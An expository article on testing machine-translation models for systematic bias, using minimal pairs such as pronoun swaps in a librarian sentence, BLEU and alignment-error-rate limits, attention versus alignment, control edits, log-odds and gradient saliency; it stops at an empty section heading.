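# Sensitivity tests for systematic bias in neural networks, with attention in machine translation as the main example

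## Sensitivity tests, translation models and attention

A sensitivity test changes one thing in a neural network's input, holds the rest fixed and measures how the output changes. Researchers use these tests to learn what a trained network depends on, which is hard to tell from its millions of parameters or its overall accuracy. Machine translation suits the method because grammar often determines how a small change in the source sentence should affect the translation.

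One such test starts from the English sentence "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books", where "she" refers to the librarian. Italian has two words for librarian, *la bibliotecaria* for a woman and *il bibliotecario* for a man, so a translator has to choose, and only the pronoun shows which is right. Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, translated the sentence with three models, changed "she" to "he" and translated it again. All three models switched from the feminine noun to the masculine one. The two English sentences form a minimal pair, meaning two inputs that differ only in the phenomenon under test.

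Other sentences are translated less accurately. In March 2025, ChatGPT translated "housekeeper" in "The cook prepared a soup for the housekeeper because he helped clean the room" as the feminine *la governante*. Two faults could explain this error. The system may have failed to respond to the pronoun, which should have affected the translation. It may also have responded to the association of housekeeping with women, which should not have affected it. In that case, the noun "housekeeper" is a spurious cue, an input feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. Women made up 87.7% of American housekeepers in 2024, so a model that picks the feminine from the noun alone will be right most of the time on text that mirrors the labour market.

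Each fault needs a different edit to test for it. Swapping the pronoun shows whether the model uses it, and the output should change. Swapping "books" for "maps" in the librarian sentence should not change the gender of the Italian noun. If it does, the model is responding to something irrelevant. The second kind of edit can also serve as a control edit, which is a change of similar size to the tested edit that should not alter the answer. Control edits give a baseline for how unstable the output is in general.

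A systematic bias is an error or dependence that recurs in the same direction whenever a given condition holds, whereas a single wrong noun could be an accident. For example, a translation model's gender errors would be systematic if nearly all of them changed feminine to masculine when the noun named a male-dominated trade, and random if they went in both directions about equally often, with no pattern to the sentences. Manna and colleagues define gender bias more narrowly, as a tendency to rely on learned statistical associations even when the context already determines the gender.

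### What an average score hides

BLEU, long the standard automatic score for translation, counts how many of the one- to four-word sequences in the model's output also occur in a human reference translation. It pools the counts over a whole test set and penalises output that is too short. *Gender in Danger?* (2020) treats BLEU as a global score that is a coarse and indirect guide to any single phenomenon, such as gender.

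If the masculine noun and article replace the feminine in one of the correct Italian translations, "L'analista ha consultato la bibliotecaria perché sa molto di libri", nine of its eleven words still match the reference (counting *L'* as a word), but only three of its eight four-word sequences do. The sentence's score therefore drops considerably. But most sentences in an ordinary test set contain no such noun, so their scores do not change, which dilutes the drop across the whole set. *The Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus 2.0* (2021) measures this dilution by comparing machine translations into Arabic with two versions of the reference, one with masculine forms throughout and one with feminine forms. The translations score 2.5 BLEU higher against the masculine version over all sentences, 4.5 higher over sentences that mark gender, and 6.2 higher over sentences that mark it in both the first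 and the second person.

An average score also counts right answers that come from the wrong cue. A model that always writes *la bibliotecaria* gets one sentence of each minimal pair right, so it scores 50% with no sensitivity to the pronoun. It would score higher on natural text, where most librarians may well be women. Belinkov and Glass (2018) point out in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* that most benchmarks come from text corpora and reflect how often each phenomenon occurs there. Such benchmarks measure average performance but can miss particular phenomena. The alternative is a challenge set, a collection of sentences written or selected to isolate one phenomenon. Manna and colleagues go further and give credit only when a model translates both sentences of a pair correctly. The best of their three models did so for 38% of pairs.

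Newer metrics do not necessarily solve the problem. Quality-estimation metrics are themselves trained models that score a translation without a reference. *Watching the Watchers* (2024) tested whether such metrics pick the correct gender form of an automatic translation and found significantly higher error rates for sentences about women than for sentences about men. *Gender in Danger?* makes BLEU more informative by pairing each correct reference with a wrong one, identical except that the gender-marked words have the opposite gender. The difference between the scores against the two references then reflects almost only gender.

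### Encoder, decoder and attention

A translation model works on a language pair, which consists of a source language and a target language in that order, so German–English and English–German are different pairs. *Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019) called the encoder–decoder design the prevailing architecture of the time. In this design, one network (the encoder) turns the source sentence into vectors (lists of numbers), and a second network (the decoder) writes the translation one word at a time. At each step, the decoder computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the source sentence and the words it has already written.

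The first models of this type passed the decoder a single fixed-length vector, however long the sentence. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this was a bottleneck and let the decoder use a separate vector for each source position. When the decoder predicts a target word, it combines these vectors using weights called its attention.

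Suppose that the source is the German sentence "Die Katze schläft" and the translation is "The cat is sleeping". The encoder produces three vectors, h₁, h₂ and h₃. The decoder has written "The" and must now predict the next word. A small network, trained together with the rest, compares the decoder's current state with each source vector and gives each a score e. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

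αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

Here i is the position of the target word and j that of the source word. With invented scores of 1, 3 and 0, the row of weights for "cat" looks like this:

| | Die | Katze | schläft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Weight | 0.114 | 0.844 | 0.042 |

The decoder computes the weighted sum of the source vectors, 0.114h₁ + 0.844h₂ + 0.042h₃, and predicts "cat" from this context vector, its own state and the previous word. It computes a new row of attention weights for "is". The training data don't record which word translates which, so training adjusts the attention weights only through their effect on the predicted words.

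In Bahdanau and colleagues' model, one network reads the sentence from left to right and another reads it from right to left. Each source vector joins the states of both, so h₂ carries information about the whole sentence, with an emphasis on the words near *Katze*. The weight of 0.844 on the second position therefore applies to this mixture, not to *Katze* alone.

Bahdanau and colleagues reported a large gain from attention in English–French translation, from 17.82 BLEU without it to 26.75 with it, using training sentences of up to 50 words. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, uses attention in place of recurrent networks. It also uses self-attention, which relates the words of one sequence to each other; here, "attention" without a qualifier means the encoder–decoder kind. A Transformer computes many rows of attention weights for each target word. OPUS-MT, one of the three models in the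 librarian test, has six decoder layers with eight attention heads each, and so computes 48 rows. Anyone describing its attention has to say which rows they mean or how they averaged them.

### Word alignment and its error rate

A word alignment is a set of links between source words and the target words they correspond to. Each link is either present or absent, and one word can have several. For example, German *übermorgen* corresponds to the four English words "the day after tomorrow". Human annotators often disagree about such cases, so Och and Ney (2003), in *Comparison of Statistical Alignment Models*, had them mark unambiguous links as sure (the set S) and ambiguous ones as possible (the set P, which includes all of S). With two annotators, the final S contains the links in both annotators' S sets, and the final P contains every link in either annotator's P set.

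The alignment error rate (AER) measures how far a predicted set of links A departs from this reference; lower is better. With |A| for the number of links in A, and A ∩ S for the links that A and S share, the formula is:

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

In the example, let the sure links be Die–The, Katze–cat and schläft–sleeping, and let schläft–is be possible, since the German verb has no separate auxiliary. Then |S| = 3 and |P| = 4. Suppose a system predicts four links: Die–The, Katze–cat, schläft–is and, wrongly, Katze–sleeping. Two of them are in S and three are in P, so AER = 1 − (2 + 3)/(4 + 3) = 2/7, or about 29%. If we instead shift each correct link one German word to the left, dropping the link for "The" because no word comes before "Die", every remaining link is wrong and AER is 100%, although the English sentence is as good as before.

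To compute AER for attention, researchers must first turn the weights into links, commonly by linking each target word to the source word with the largest weight. They also feed the model the reference translation word by word, because its own output might differ from the sentence the annotators aligned.

AER can give two alignments the same score even when one finds half as many sure links as the other. *Measuring Word Alignment Quality for Statistical Machine Translation* (Fraser and Marcu, 2007) compares two alignments of 100 links each against 100 sure links. One has 50 links in S and 50 in P, and the other has 25 in S and 75 in P. Both get an AER of 50%. A system can therefore improve its AER by proposing only a few links that are likely to be correct. In the paper's French–English experiments with older statistical systems, alignment accuracy measured by AER explained only 16% of the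 variation in BLEU, and Fraser and Marcu advised against using AER at all. Researchers kept using it, and *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (Li, 2022) still calls it the standard metric. AER measures disagreement with annotators, but it is weak evidence of translation quality.

### Attention as alignment, and three claims to keep apart

Bahdanau and colleagues, who invented attention, called the scoring network an alignment model and interpreted each weight as the probability that a target word "is aligned to, or translated from" a source word. As evidence, they plotted the weights for four sentences. Most of the weight lay along the diagonal, as one would expect for English and French, and the weights also followed changes in word order. For "European Economic Area", the model attended first to "Area" when producing *zone*, then worked backwards through the phrase.

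One of their examples fits the interpretation poorly. French has several forms of "the", and the choice of *l'* in *l'homme* depends on the next word. When the model produced *l'*, it put weight on both "the" and "man", which Bahdanau and colleagues counted as an advantage over a strict alignment. It is an advantage for translation, but the weight on "man" marks a word that helps with the choice of *l'*, while the word that corresponds to *l'* is still "the". Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, make the same point about verbs, where attention to the subject and object may help to determine the verb's meaning.

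So a mismatch between attention and alignment does not show that anything has gone wrong. There are three separate claims to test: that the translation is wrong, that the attention differs from the alignment, and that the model relies on the wrong input. A bilingual reader can check the translation, and the attention can be compared with annotated links to see whether it differs from the alignment. Reliance is causal, so the direct way to test it is to change the input and see what happens to the output.

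Any of the claims can hold without the others. A model can attend to the German noun *Bank*, depend on it appropriately, and still write "bank" when the sentence is about a bench. Koehn and Knowles found a German–English model whose attention was off by one position but whose translations were good. That model may have relied on the right words, since each source vector also carries information about its neighbours. A model that writes *la bibliotecaria* by default produces a correct translation from the wrong input whenever the librarian is a woman.

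Finding information inside a network also does not show that the network uses it. Belinkov and Glass describe an experiment in which a classifier could read the correct tense off a translation model's sentence vectors about 90% of the time, while the translations had the correct tense only 79% of the time, so some of the information went unused. Researchers therefore also compute saliency, a score for how much an input word affects a given prediction, either from gradients (how fast the prediction changes under tiny changes to the input) or from perturbed inputs. They have to question the faithfulness of both saliency scores and attention weights, meaning how closely these explanations reflect what the model computed, whether or not people find them plausible. Since nobody knows beforehand what an ordinary trained model relies on, researchers sometimes check a test on a planted bias, a spurious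 cue that they put into the training data.

### Encoder–decoder models in 2026

Large language models now lead the field, and *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) describes state-of-the-art translation systems as predominantly decoder-only. Encoder–decoder models are still used as smaller, openly available translation systems. The three in the librarian test, OPUS-MT, NLLB-200 and mBART, were among the most widely used open translation models on the sharing site Hugging Face in 2025. The version of NLLB-200 in that test has 600 million parameters, while each decoder-only model in the 2026 paper has 7 billion. The larger models were not generally better at using the pronoun.

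A decoder-only model has no separate encoder. It receives an instruction such as "Translate the following text from English into Italian", then the source sentence, and continues the same sequence with the translation. All of its attention is self-attention, so the row of weights for an Italian word covers the instruction, the English sentence and the Italian words already written. To compare the row with a word alignment, a researcher must first extract the weights on the English sentence and decide what to do with the rest. A sensitivity test does not require this step, because the tester keeps the instruction fixed, edits the source sentence and compares the two translations.

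## Building inputs that differ in one respect

A tester builds a minimal pair in steps: name the phenomenon, state the correct response, make the edit, check that nothing else has changed, and add a control edit. Suppose the tester wants to know whether an English–German model translates negation correctly. "Negation" is too broad a name, because English negates with "not", "no" and prefixes such as "un-", and a model may handle one better than another. The tester therefore chooses the prefix and picks the sentence "The timing of the visit is uncertain".

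Before running the model, the tester writes down how the German translation should change when "uncertain" becomes "certain". It should lose its negation, and the tester lists every acceptable form, including *sicher*, *gewiss* and *steht fest* ("is settled"), because someone who decides after seeing the output can find a reason to accept almost anything. The tester then makes the edit and checks that the new sentence is grammatical, sounds natural and differs from the original only in the negation. A control edit swaps "visit" for "meeting", which should not affect the adjective. If the adjective changes polarity anyway, the model is unstable on this sentence, and its response to "certain" is weaker evidence of how it handles negation.

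### Invariance and directional tests

The usual names for these expectations come from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language-processing models. An invariance test makes an edit that should leave the output the same. A directional test makes an edit that should change the output in a stated way. Ribeiro and colleagues adapted both from metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique that checks how outputs relate to each other rather than comparing each with a known answer, so neither test needs labelled data.

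Their examples include sentiment analysis, in which a model classifies a text as positive or negative. Changing the place name in a tweet addressed to an airline should not affect the prediction, but it did in 20.8% of cases for Google's commercial system. Adding a sentence such as "You are lame" should not make the prediction more positive, but the sentiment score from Google's system rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

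In translation, changing "organized" to "organised" in an English question is an invariance test, since the German should stay the same. Changing "uncertain" to "certain" is a directional test, as is the pronoun swap in the librarian sentence. Many edits combine both expectations. If a coach carries 45 passengers instead of 43, only the number in the translation should change.

Ferrando, Sperber and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Behavioral Testing in Machine Translation*, considered both kinds of test less suitable for translation because a sentence can have so many correct translations. A model that switches from *Zeitpunkt* to *Termin* for "timing" after a control edit has not necessarily made a mistake. They instead used a third type of CheckList test, the minimum functionality test, which consists of simple inputs with known answers, and checked only the part of the translation under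 test. For a sentence about running three miles, a German translation passes if it contains *Meilen* or *mi* and fails if it has *km*.

The same restriction makes invariance and directional tests workable. The tester states an expectation for the number, the polarity of the adjective or the gender of the noun, and ignores rewording elsewhere. Even a narrow expectation can require judgement. One commercial system failed the Spanish integer test largely because it wrote numbers such as "12,577" with a comma, which is acceptable in some countries.

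Metamorphic tests are now common for language models generally. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes a review of 1,024 papers that yielded 191 expected relations between outputs, covering 24 language tasks. The reviewers implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three large language models. The article also notes that a failed test of ordinary software leads to code that someone can fix, while the cause of a language model's failure may lie in billions of parameters and in training data the tester has never seen.

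### Contrastive translation pairs

The edit can also go into the translation. Sennrich (2017), in *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?*, paired correct human translations with copies that contain one inserted error, and tested whether a model gives the correct version the higher probability. This works because the decoder's word probabilities can also score a sentence that it did not write. The tester feeds it the given translation word by word and averages the log probabilities:

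score(Y | X) = (1/|Y|) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | X, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

X is the source sentence, Y is its translation, yᵢ is the i-th word of Y, and |Y| is the length of Y. A model that ranked the two versions at random would put the correct one first half the time. The test doesn't need a list of acceptable translations, since the model only ranks two.

Sennrich's test set, LingEval97, has about 97,000 such pairs. He made them by using simple rules to insert the errors into 22,191 English–German sentence pairs used in WMT, an annual translation competition. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which two of his models preferred the correct translation. The subword model works with frequent pieces of words, found by an algorithm called byte-pair encoding, and the character model works with single letters.

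| Error | What the rule changes | Pairs | Subword model | Character model | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase agreement | Gender of an article | 21,813 | 95.6 | 93.9 | 99.4 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Number of the verb | 35,105 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 99.8 |
| Verb particle | *ruht sich aus* ("is resting") to *ruht sich an* | 2,450 | 91.1 | 86.7 | 99.8 |
| Negation inserted | Adds *nicht* or *un-*, or turns *ein* into *kein* | 22,760 | 97.9 | 98.5 | 99.9 |
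| Negation deleted | The reverse | 4,043 | 91.5 | 89.3 | 98.5 |
| Misspelt name | Swaps two letters of a name not seen in training | 3,490 | 96.1 | 98.3 | 99.0 |

The two models had almost the same BLEU score on the 2016 test set, 26.7 for subwords and 26.2 for characters. They were also close on subject–verb agreement when the two words were adjacent, at 95.2% and 94.5%. When more than 15 words separated them, the subword model still reached 90.7% but the character model fell to 82.3%, a gap that the BLEU scores did not reflect. The results also justify defining the phenomenon narrowly, because the subword model detected a missing *nicht* in 93.0% of pairs but a missing *un-* in only 86.5%.

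A contrastive pair does not show which source words the model used. In *dass der Plan verabschiedet wird* ("that the plan will be approved"), a model can reject the plural *werden* because it does not agree with *der Plan*, without using the English source. But the German is often fluent with or without *nicht*, and then the model can detect a missing *nicht* only by using the English.

Scoring a given sentence also differs from translating freely. For "Robert Lewandowski had the best opportunities in the first half", the human translator began with the object, *Die besten Gelegenheiten*. The character model assigned a higher probability to a version of that translation with a plural verb, which the test counted as an error. But the model's own translation, which began with Lewandowski, was correct, and the model assigned it a far higher probability than either version in the test. A model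 may also assign a higher probability to the correct member of a pair and still make the same error when it translates on its own.

Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, measured how misleading this can be by testing for errors that translation models hardly ever make. In one test they replaced a random noun in the German with *Ding* ("thing"), producing sentences like *Die Prager Börse stürzt gegen Ding ins Minus* ("The Prague stock exchange plunges into the red towards thing"). Their distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones' output, scored the correct version higher in only 94.7% of pairs. This result suggests a bias towards *Ding* that does not appear in the models' actual translations.

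Vamvas and Sennrich's explanation is that a model translating freely continues its own words, whereas scoring makes it continue a human translator's, and the distilled models had never seen human translations in training. When they built the pairs from the output of commercial translation systems instead, accuracy on the *Ding* test rose to 98.7%. For deletion of *un-*, an error that models do make, it rose from 78.3% to 93.9%, so a large part of the apparent weakness came from the test sentences. They recommend machine-generated pairs for predicting how a model will translate. Human-written pairs remain useful for models that have to continue someone else's text, as in interactive translation tools. Vamvas and Sennrich dropped machine-generated sentences that they could not check automatically, which shrank their set for subject–verb agreement from 31,978 pairs to 6,701.

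### Trivial edits and the need for a control

An edit to the source can change the translation for reasons other than the phenomenon being tested. Fadaee and Monz (2020), in *The Unreasonable Volatility of Neural Machine Translation Models*, studied how much translations change after edits that should hardly matter. They trained a recurrent model and a Transformer on standard German and English data, and generated 10,000 variations of WMT test sentences by deleting a common adverb, raising a number by one to five, inserting a common word, or changing the gender of a person. They inserted a word only where the two words on either side made it likely, and they left out negation because it can restructure the whole translation.

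For each pair of translations, Fadaee and Monz counted the subword pieces they would need to insert, delete or replace to turn one translation into the other, and measured the distance between the first and last edit. Ideally, only one or two pieces change, in one place. They called a change major if both numbers exceeded 10, and found major changes in 18% of variations for the recurrent model and 13% for the Transformer.

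Some one-word edits change the translation in surprising ways. A German news report described an accident involving a coach with 43 senior citizens as passengers. When Fadaee and Monz changed 43 to 45, the translation became "a 45-year-old coach as a passenger". The Transformer correctly translated *erleichtert* as "relieved" in *Ich bin erleichtert und sehr bescheiden* ("I am relieved and very humble"), but translated it as "easier" when they removed *sehr* ("very"), which modifies *bescheiden* ("humble").

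Other major changes are harmless paraphrases, so Fadaee and Monz also had annotators compare translation quality in 400 randomly chosen cases. The edit changed the quality in 26% of variations for the recurrent model and 19% for the Transformer. These models are old, so the percentages may not hold for current systems. But small changes in wording can still affect large language models. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) reports that spelling errors in the prompt affected all the tested models, to a similar degree across language pairs, so there is good reason to keep the instruction fixed.

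Testers need control edits because of this volatility. Suppose a tester swaps "he" for "she" in 200 English sentences, and an Italian noun changes gender in 60 of the translations. If changing a number in the same 200 sentences also flips the noun's gender in 10, general instability could account for about 10 of the 60. The tester then needs a statistical test to judge whether the remaining difference exceeds chance. Fadaee and Monz's overall rates could not replace this control, because they pool four edits, including the gender swap itself, and count changes anywhere in the sentence. A useful control applies to the same sentences as the tested edit, changes about as many words at a similar distance from the noun, and uses words of similar frequency. Deleting an adverb is a poor control for a pronoun swap because it also shortens the sentence.

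Tests of translation metrics need the same safeguard. For *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026) built 1,031 pairs in which the edit introduces an error, such as "king" for "duke", and 334 in which it makes an acceptable change, such as different punctuation or a Chinese name added in brackets. A metric that lowered its score after every edit would look sensitive on the first set but fail on the second. Most metrics tolerated the acceptable changes, but BLEU penalised the removal of a space from a romanised name. None of the metrics reliably detected a wrong tense or a wrong title.

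### Templates, rules and language models

Hand-written templates give the tester the most control. A CheckList template is a sentence with slots, such as "I didn't love the food" with slots for the negation, the verb and the noun. Ten fillers for each slot give 1,000 sentences, and the tester knows exactly how any two of them differ. But all 1,000 share one structure, so a model may do well or badly on them for reasons that have little to do with negation. The CheckList software saves effort by having a language model suggest fillers, which the tester sorts. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

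Rules that edit existing text produce more varied sentences, because people wrote the originals for other purposes. The rules need reliable grammatical analysis, so Sennrich used a parser and a morphological analyser, and changed an article's gender only where its case and number were unambiguous. The number of pairs also depends on what the text contains, which is why LingEval97 has fourteen times as many pairs for subject–verb agreement as for verb particles.

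Language models can write sentences and edits that no simple rule could produce. Ferrando and colleagues asked ChatGPT for English sentences that each contain exactly one item of a given type, such as a currency or a web address. The share of sentences that passed their filters for duplicates and extra items ranged from 62% for integers to 89% for emojis. The sentences sometimes had little variety, and only 5.2% of the currency sentences mentioned a new currency. They still revealed errors that an average score would hide, such as a Spanish model that translated part of a web address, turning "scientificjournal" into *cientificojournal*.

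ChatGPT also supplied the lists of correct translations. These were incomplete for currencies, large numbers and physical units, so many correct translations failed until someone extended the lists. For idioms, Ferrando and colleagues used a model that scores similarity of meaning to compare each translation with one correct and one overly literal rendering. When they checked 100 English–German passes by hand, 59 should have failed, so the pass rate is not a reliable measure.

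*Towards General Error Diagnosis via Behavioral Testing in Machine Translation* (2023) uses another method to get a reference translation for each edited sentence. It masks corresponding segments in a source sentence and its human translation, then has ChatGPT fill both gaps together so that the edits match.

More recent work often combines methods. Quinjica and colleagues used rules to swap pronouns and titles, and a language model for edits that require understanding the sentence, such as dropping its subject or replacing the classical sense of a Chinese word with the modern one. Two co-authors trained in Classical Chinese then checked at least 100 examples of each type. They agreed on 67%, with a kappa of 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The final test set contains only pairs in which the edit clearly made the intended change and no other. Since trained readers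 disagreed about a third of the edits, an unchecked test set probably contains many that miss the intended change or make others.

The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes language models that also propose the expected relation between outputs and run the whole cycle of tests as agents. This saves labour, but if the same model writes both the edit and the expected response, one misunderstanding can make both wrong and the test still look consistent. A person should at least approve the expected response.

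Some automatic methods are designed to make inputs harder to translate. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026), for example, trains a language model to rewrite source sentences for this purpose. Such rewrites are good for finding failures in strong systems but less useful for explaining those failures. If a rewrite changes both vocabulary and sentence structure, it does not show which change caused the failure.

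### How an edit goes wrong

An edit can make a sentence unnatural. Fadaee and Monz acknowledge that their number rule could produce "She was born on October 34th", but argue that this hardly matters for translation. That is plausible for a date that the model only has to copy, but an oddity matters more when it affects the words under test. *Controlled Evaluation of Grammatical Knowledge in Mandarin Chinese Language Models* (2021) criticises an earlier Chinese test set because its partly automatic method can produce nonsensical sentences, and uses hand-written sentences instead. Translating edited sentences into other languages can also make them unnatural. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), edits written in English and then machine-translated were on average 38% less fluent than edits written directly in the target language. A change in a model's output may therefore be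 due to clumsy wording rather than the intended difference.

A difference in word frequency is harder to notice. In the example about the visit, "certain" is much more common than "uncertain", so a model might translate "certain" better only because it has seen the word more often. For most error types, Sennrich recorded how often the affected word occurred in the training data, so that users can separate rare words from common ones. Similarly, his verb particle errors use particles that never occurred with the verb in the training data, so a model could reject *ruht sich an* just because the combination is new to it, without having learned anything general about German verbs. Some tests use unfamiliar words on purpose. *Automatically Generating Chinese Homophone Words to Probe Machine Translation Estimation Systems* (2025) replaces slang words in 167 Chinese sentences with newly generated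 words that sound the same, on the expectation that quality scores for the translations will stay about the same.

An edit may also change how the model splits the sentence. A subword model might treat "certain" as one piece and "uncertain" as two, "un" and "certain". Removing the prefix then shortens the input by one position and shifts every later word, which complicates comparing attention weights before and after the edit. The tester can run both sentences through the model's own splitter and either discard pairs of unequal length or analyse them separately. Replacing "uncertain" with "unclear" is a good additional control if both words split into the same number of pieces, because it changes the adjective but keeps the negation.

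Finally, the edit can unintentionally change the meaning. German *sie* means both "she" and "they", so changing the number of the verb after it can produce a grammatical German sentence about different people. That sentence is still a wrong translation, but the pair now tests whether the model translates the English pronoun correctly, not whether it can make a verb agree with its subject. Sennrich counted 2,520 such pairs separately. His models chose correctly in about 87% of them, compared with 91% to 93% for subject–verb agreement as a whole.

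The task also determines which changes of meaning are harmless. To test sentiment analysis, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced "Sharon" with "Erin" in a tweet that called her a saviour. "Jon" would have worked equally well, since the praise is the same. In translation into Spanish, however, changing "Sharon" to "Jon" should also change *salvadora* to *salvador*, so a test that required the rest of the output to stay the same would count a correct translation as a failure.

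Human checks catch many of these faults. Annotators for *RuBLiMP* (2024), a set of Russian minimal pairs, had to reject a pair if it was implausible, failed to isolate the stated feature, altered several features or contained two grammatical sentences. For each type of pair, Sennrich took 20 that his best system had got wrong and tried to pick the correct translation himself. Some of the supposedly correct translations contained errors, and other pairs were undecidable, such as those that depended on the gender of "the 20-year-old". His estimates of human accuracy are therefore below 100%, and a model's score should be compared with them.

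## Measuring how strongly the model responds

The simplest measure is how often the output changes. In the librarian test, this is the share of pairs in which the Italian noun switches gender. The measure works on any system that returns a translation, but it misses responses too weak to change the output.

Suppose a model gives *la bibliotecaria* a probability of 0.80 when the English pronoun is "she" and 0.60 when it is "he", and gives *il bibliotecario* the remaining probability. Changing the pronoun from "she" to "he" doubles the probability of the masculine form from 0.20 to 0.40, but the output is feminine both times, so a count of changed outputs shows no response.

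The change in log-odds puts a size on this effect. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability of everything else, p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. Here the odds of the feminine fall from 4 to 1.5:

ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.60/0.40) = 1.386 − 0.405 = 0.981

Log-odds give more weight to changes near 0 and 1 than a plain difference in probability does. A fall from 0.999 to 0.990 is a difference of only 0.009, but the alternative has become ten times as likely and the log-odds fall by 2.31. This sensitivity helps a tester who wants to know whether the model uses the pronoun at all, but it is less helpful for predicting what users will see, because no ordinary translation would change. Tiny fluctuations in a very confident model can also produce large changes in log-odds, so the control edits need the same measurement.

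Log-odds can also be added. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) writes Bayes' rule as a sum, in which the log-odds after seeing some evidence equal the log-odds before it plus the weight of that evidence. A neural network need not combine evidence this way, but the sum is a useful approximation. If "she" and "he" shift the log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions, the model's log-odds without the pronoun are the midpoint of 1.386 and 0.405, about 0.90 in favour of the feminine, and each pronoun shifts them by 0.49. The noun stays feminine with either pronoun because a shift of 0.49 is too small to reverse a preference of 0.90.

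### Choosing which words to compare

The model writes *la* before *bibliotecaria*. Once it has written the feminine article, the feminine noun is almost certain to follow, whichever pronoun the English uses. A tester who measures only the noun would find almost no effect, so the comparison has to cover the whole phrase or start at the first word where the two versions differ. Everything before that point must be the same in both runs.

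Words written in several pieces need similar care. Italian *professore*, a male professor, also begins *professoressa*, a female professor. If a model gives *professore* a probability of 0.50 and then continues with *ssa* 40% of the time, the masculine word has a probability of 0.30. *The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by including the probability that the next piece starts a new word or is punctuation.

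A further difficulty is that the model spreads its probability over a whole vocabulary, so an edit can lower the feminine form by making a synonym more likely. Conti and colleagues studied this in speech translation, where English "curious" becomes Italian *curiosa* or *curioso* depending on the speaker. They blanked out parts of the recording and compared two scores for the effect on the form the model chose, t, and the alternative, f. With p for the original probability and p̃ for the probability after the change, the scores are:

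difference score = (p(t) − p̃(t)) − (p(f) − p̃(f))

relative score = p(t)/(p(t) + p(f)) − p̃(t)/(p̃(t) + p̃(f))

The two measures can give different results. In a hypothetical example, edit A halves the probability of both the feminine and masculine forms, while edit B shifts probability from the feminine form to the masculine.

| | Before | After edit A | After edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine (t) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
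| Masculine (f) | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| Difference score | | 0.295 | 0.190 |
| Relative score | | 0 | 0.150 |
| Fall in ln(p(t)/p(f)) | | 0 | 2.48 |

Only edit B affects gender, but the difference score is higher for edit A. When the model strongly favours one form, the other contributes almost nothing to the difference score. In Conti and colleagues' English–French data, maps that ignored the alternative had a correlation of 0.93 with maps made with the difference score, but only 0.33 with maps made with the relative score. The logarithm of the ratio between the two forms has the same advantage as the relative score, and it equals the ordinary log-odds when no third option exists.

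Comparing the model's word with a specific alternative can reveal influences that we would miss by looking only at the probability of the word it chose. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an English–French model that writes *il* for a vase. The English word "vase" scores highly as an influence on *il* with both methods. The masculine *nouveau vase*, in the French the model has already written, also becomes important when we ask why it wrote *il* rather than *elle*.

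### Gradient saliency

A minimal pair measures the effect of one chosen edit. Saliency methods score every source word at once, which is useful when the tester doesn't know which words to edit. Using the gradient to calculate saliency takes the least compute.

At its input, the network represents each word as a vector x, called an embedding. Let p(x) be the probability of a given target word as a function of one source word's embedding, with everything else fixed. For a small move from x to x′, the first-order Taylor expansion approximates the new probability with a straight line:

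p(x′) ≈ p(x) + ∇p(x) · (x′ − x)

The gradient ∇p(x) has one entry for each number in the embedding, giving the rate at which the probability rises as that number rises. The dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results. To turn the gradient into a score for the word, the tester has to decide what to compare the word with. Setting x′ to a vector of zeros and rearranging gives:

p(x) − p(0) ≈ ∇p(x) · x

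The right-hand side is the gradient times the embedding, the score used in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Xu and Koehn, 2019). It estimates how much the word adds to the probability compared with a blank. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) instead takes the absolute value of each entry of the gradient, and averaging these values gives one score per word.

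The two scores can disagree completely. Take a gradient of (0.2, −0.1) and an embedding of (1, 2):

gradient times embedding = 0.2 × 1 + (−0.1) × 2 = 0

mean absolute gradient = (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15

The zero means that shrinking the embedding slightly towards a blank would not affect the probability, because the effects of its two numbers cancel. But if another word has the embedding (0, 3), the Taylor expansion predicts that swapping it in changes the probability by 0.2 × (−1) + (−0.1) × 1 = −0.3. A word with zero saliency by this score can therefore still have a large effect on the probability when it is swapped in a minimal pair.

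The mean absolute gradient has a different weakness in that it has no sign. Ding and colleagues give an example where it makes the German word *nur* ("only") look important for the English word "should". Their own score is strongly negative there, which means *nur* made "should" less likely. They argue that a score without a sign is good enough for analysing errors but not for finding which words translate each other. With smoothing, their signed score matched human word alignments much better than attention did.

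Multiplying by the input also makes the score depend on how the input is encoded. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black pixels have the value 0, this kind of score can never highlight a black ball on a white background. For words, using a zero vector as the blank input is equally arbitrary, since it need not resemble any input the model saw in training.

### Saturation and SmoothGrad

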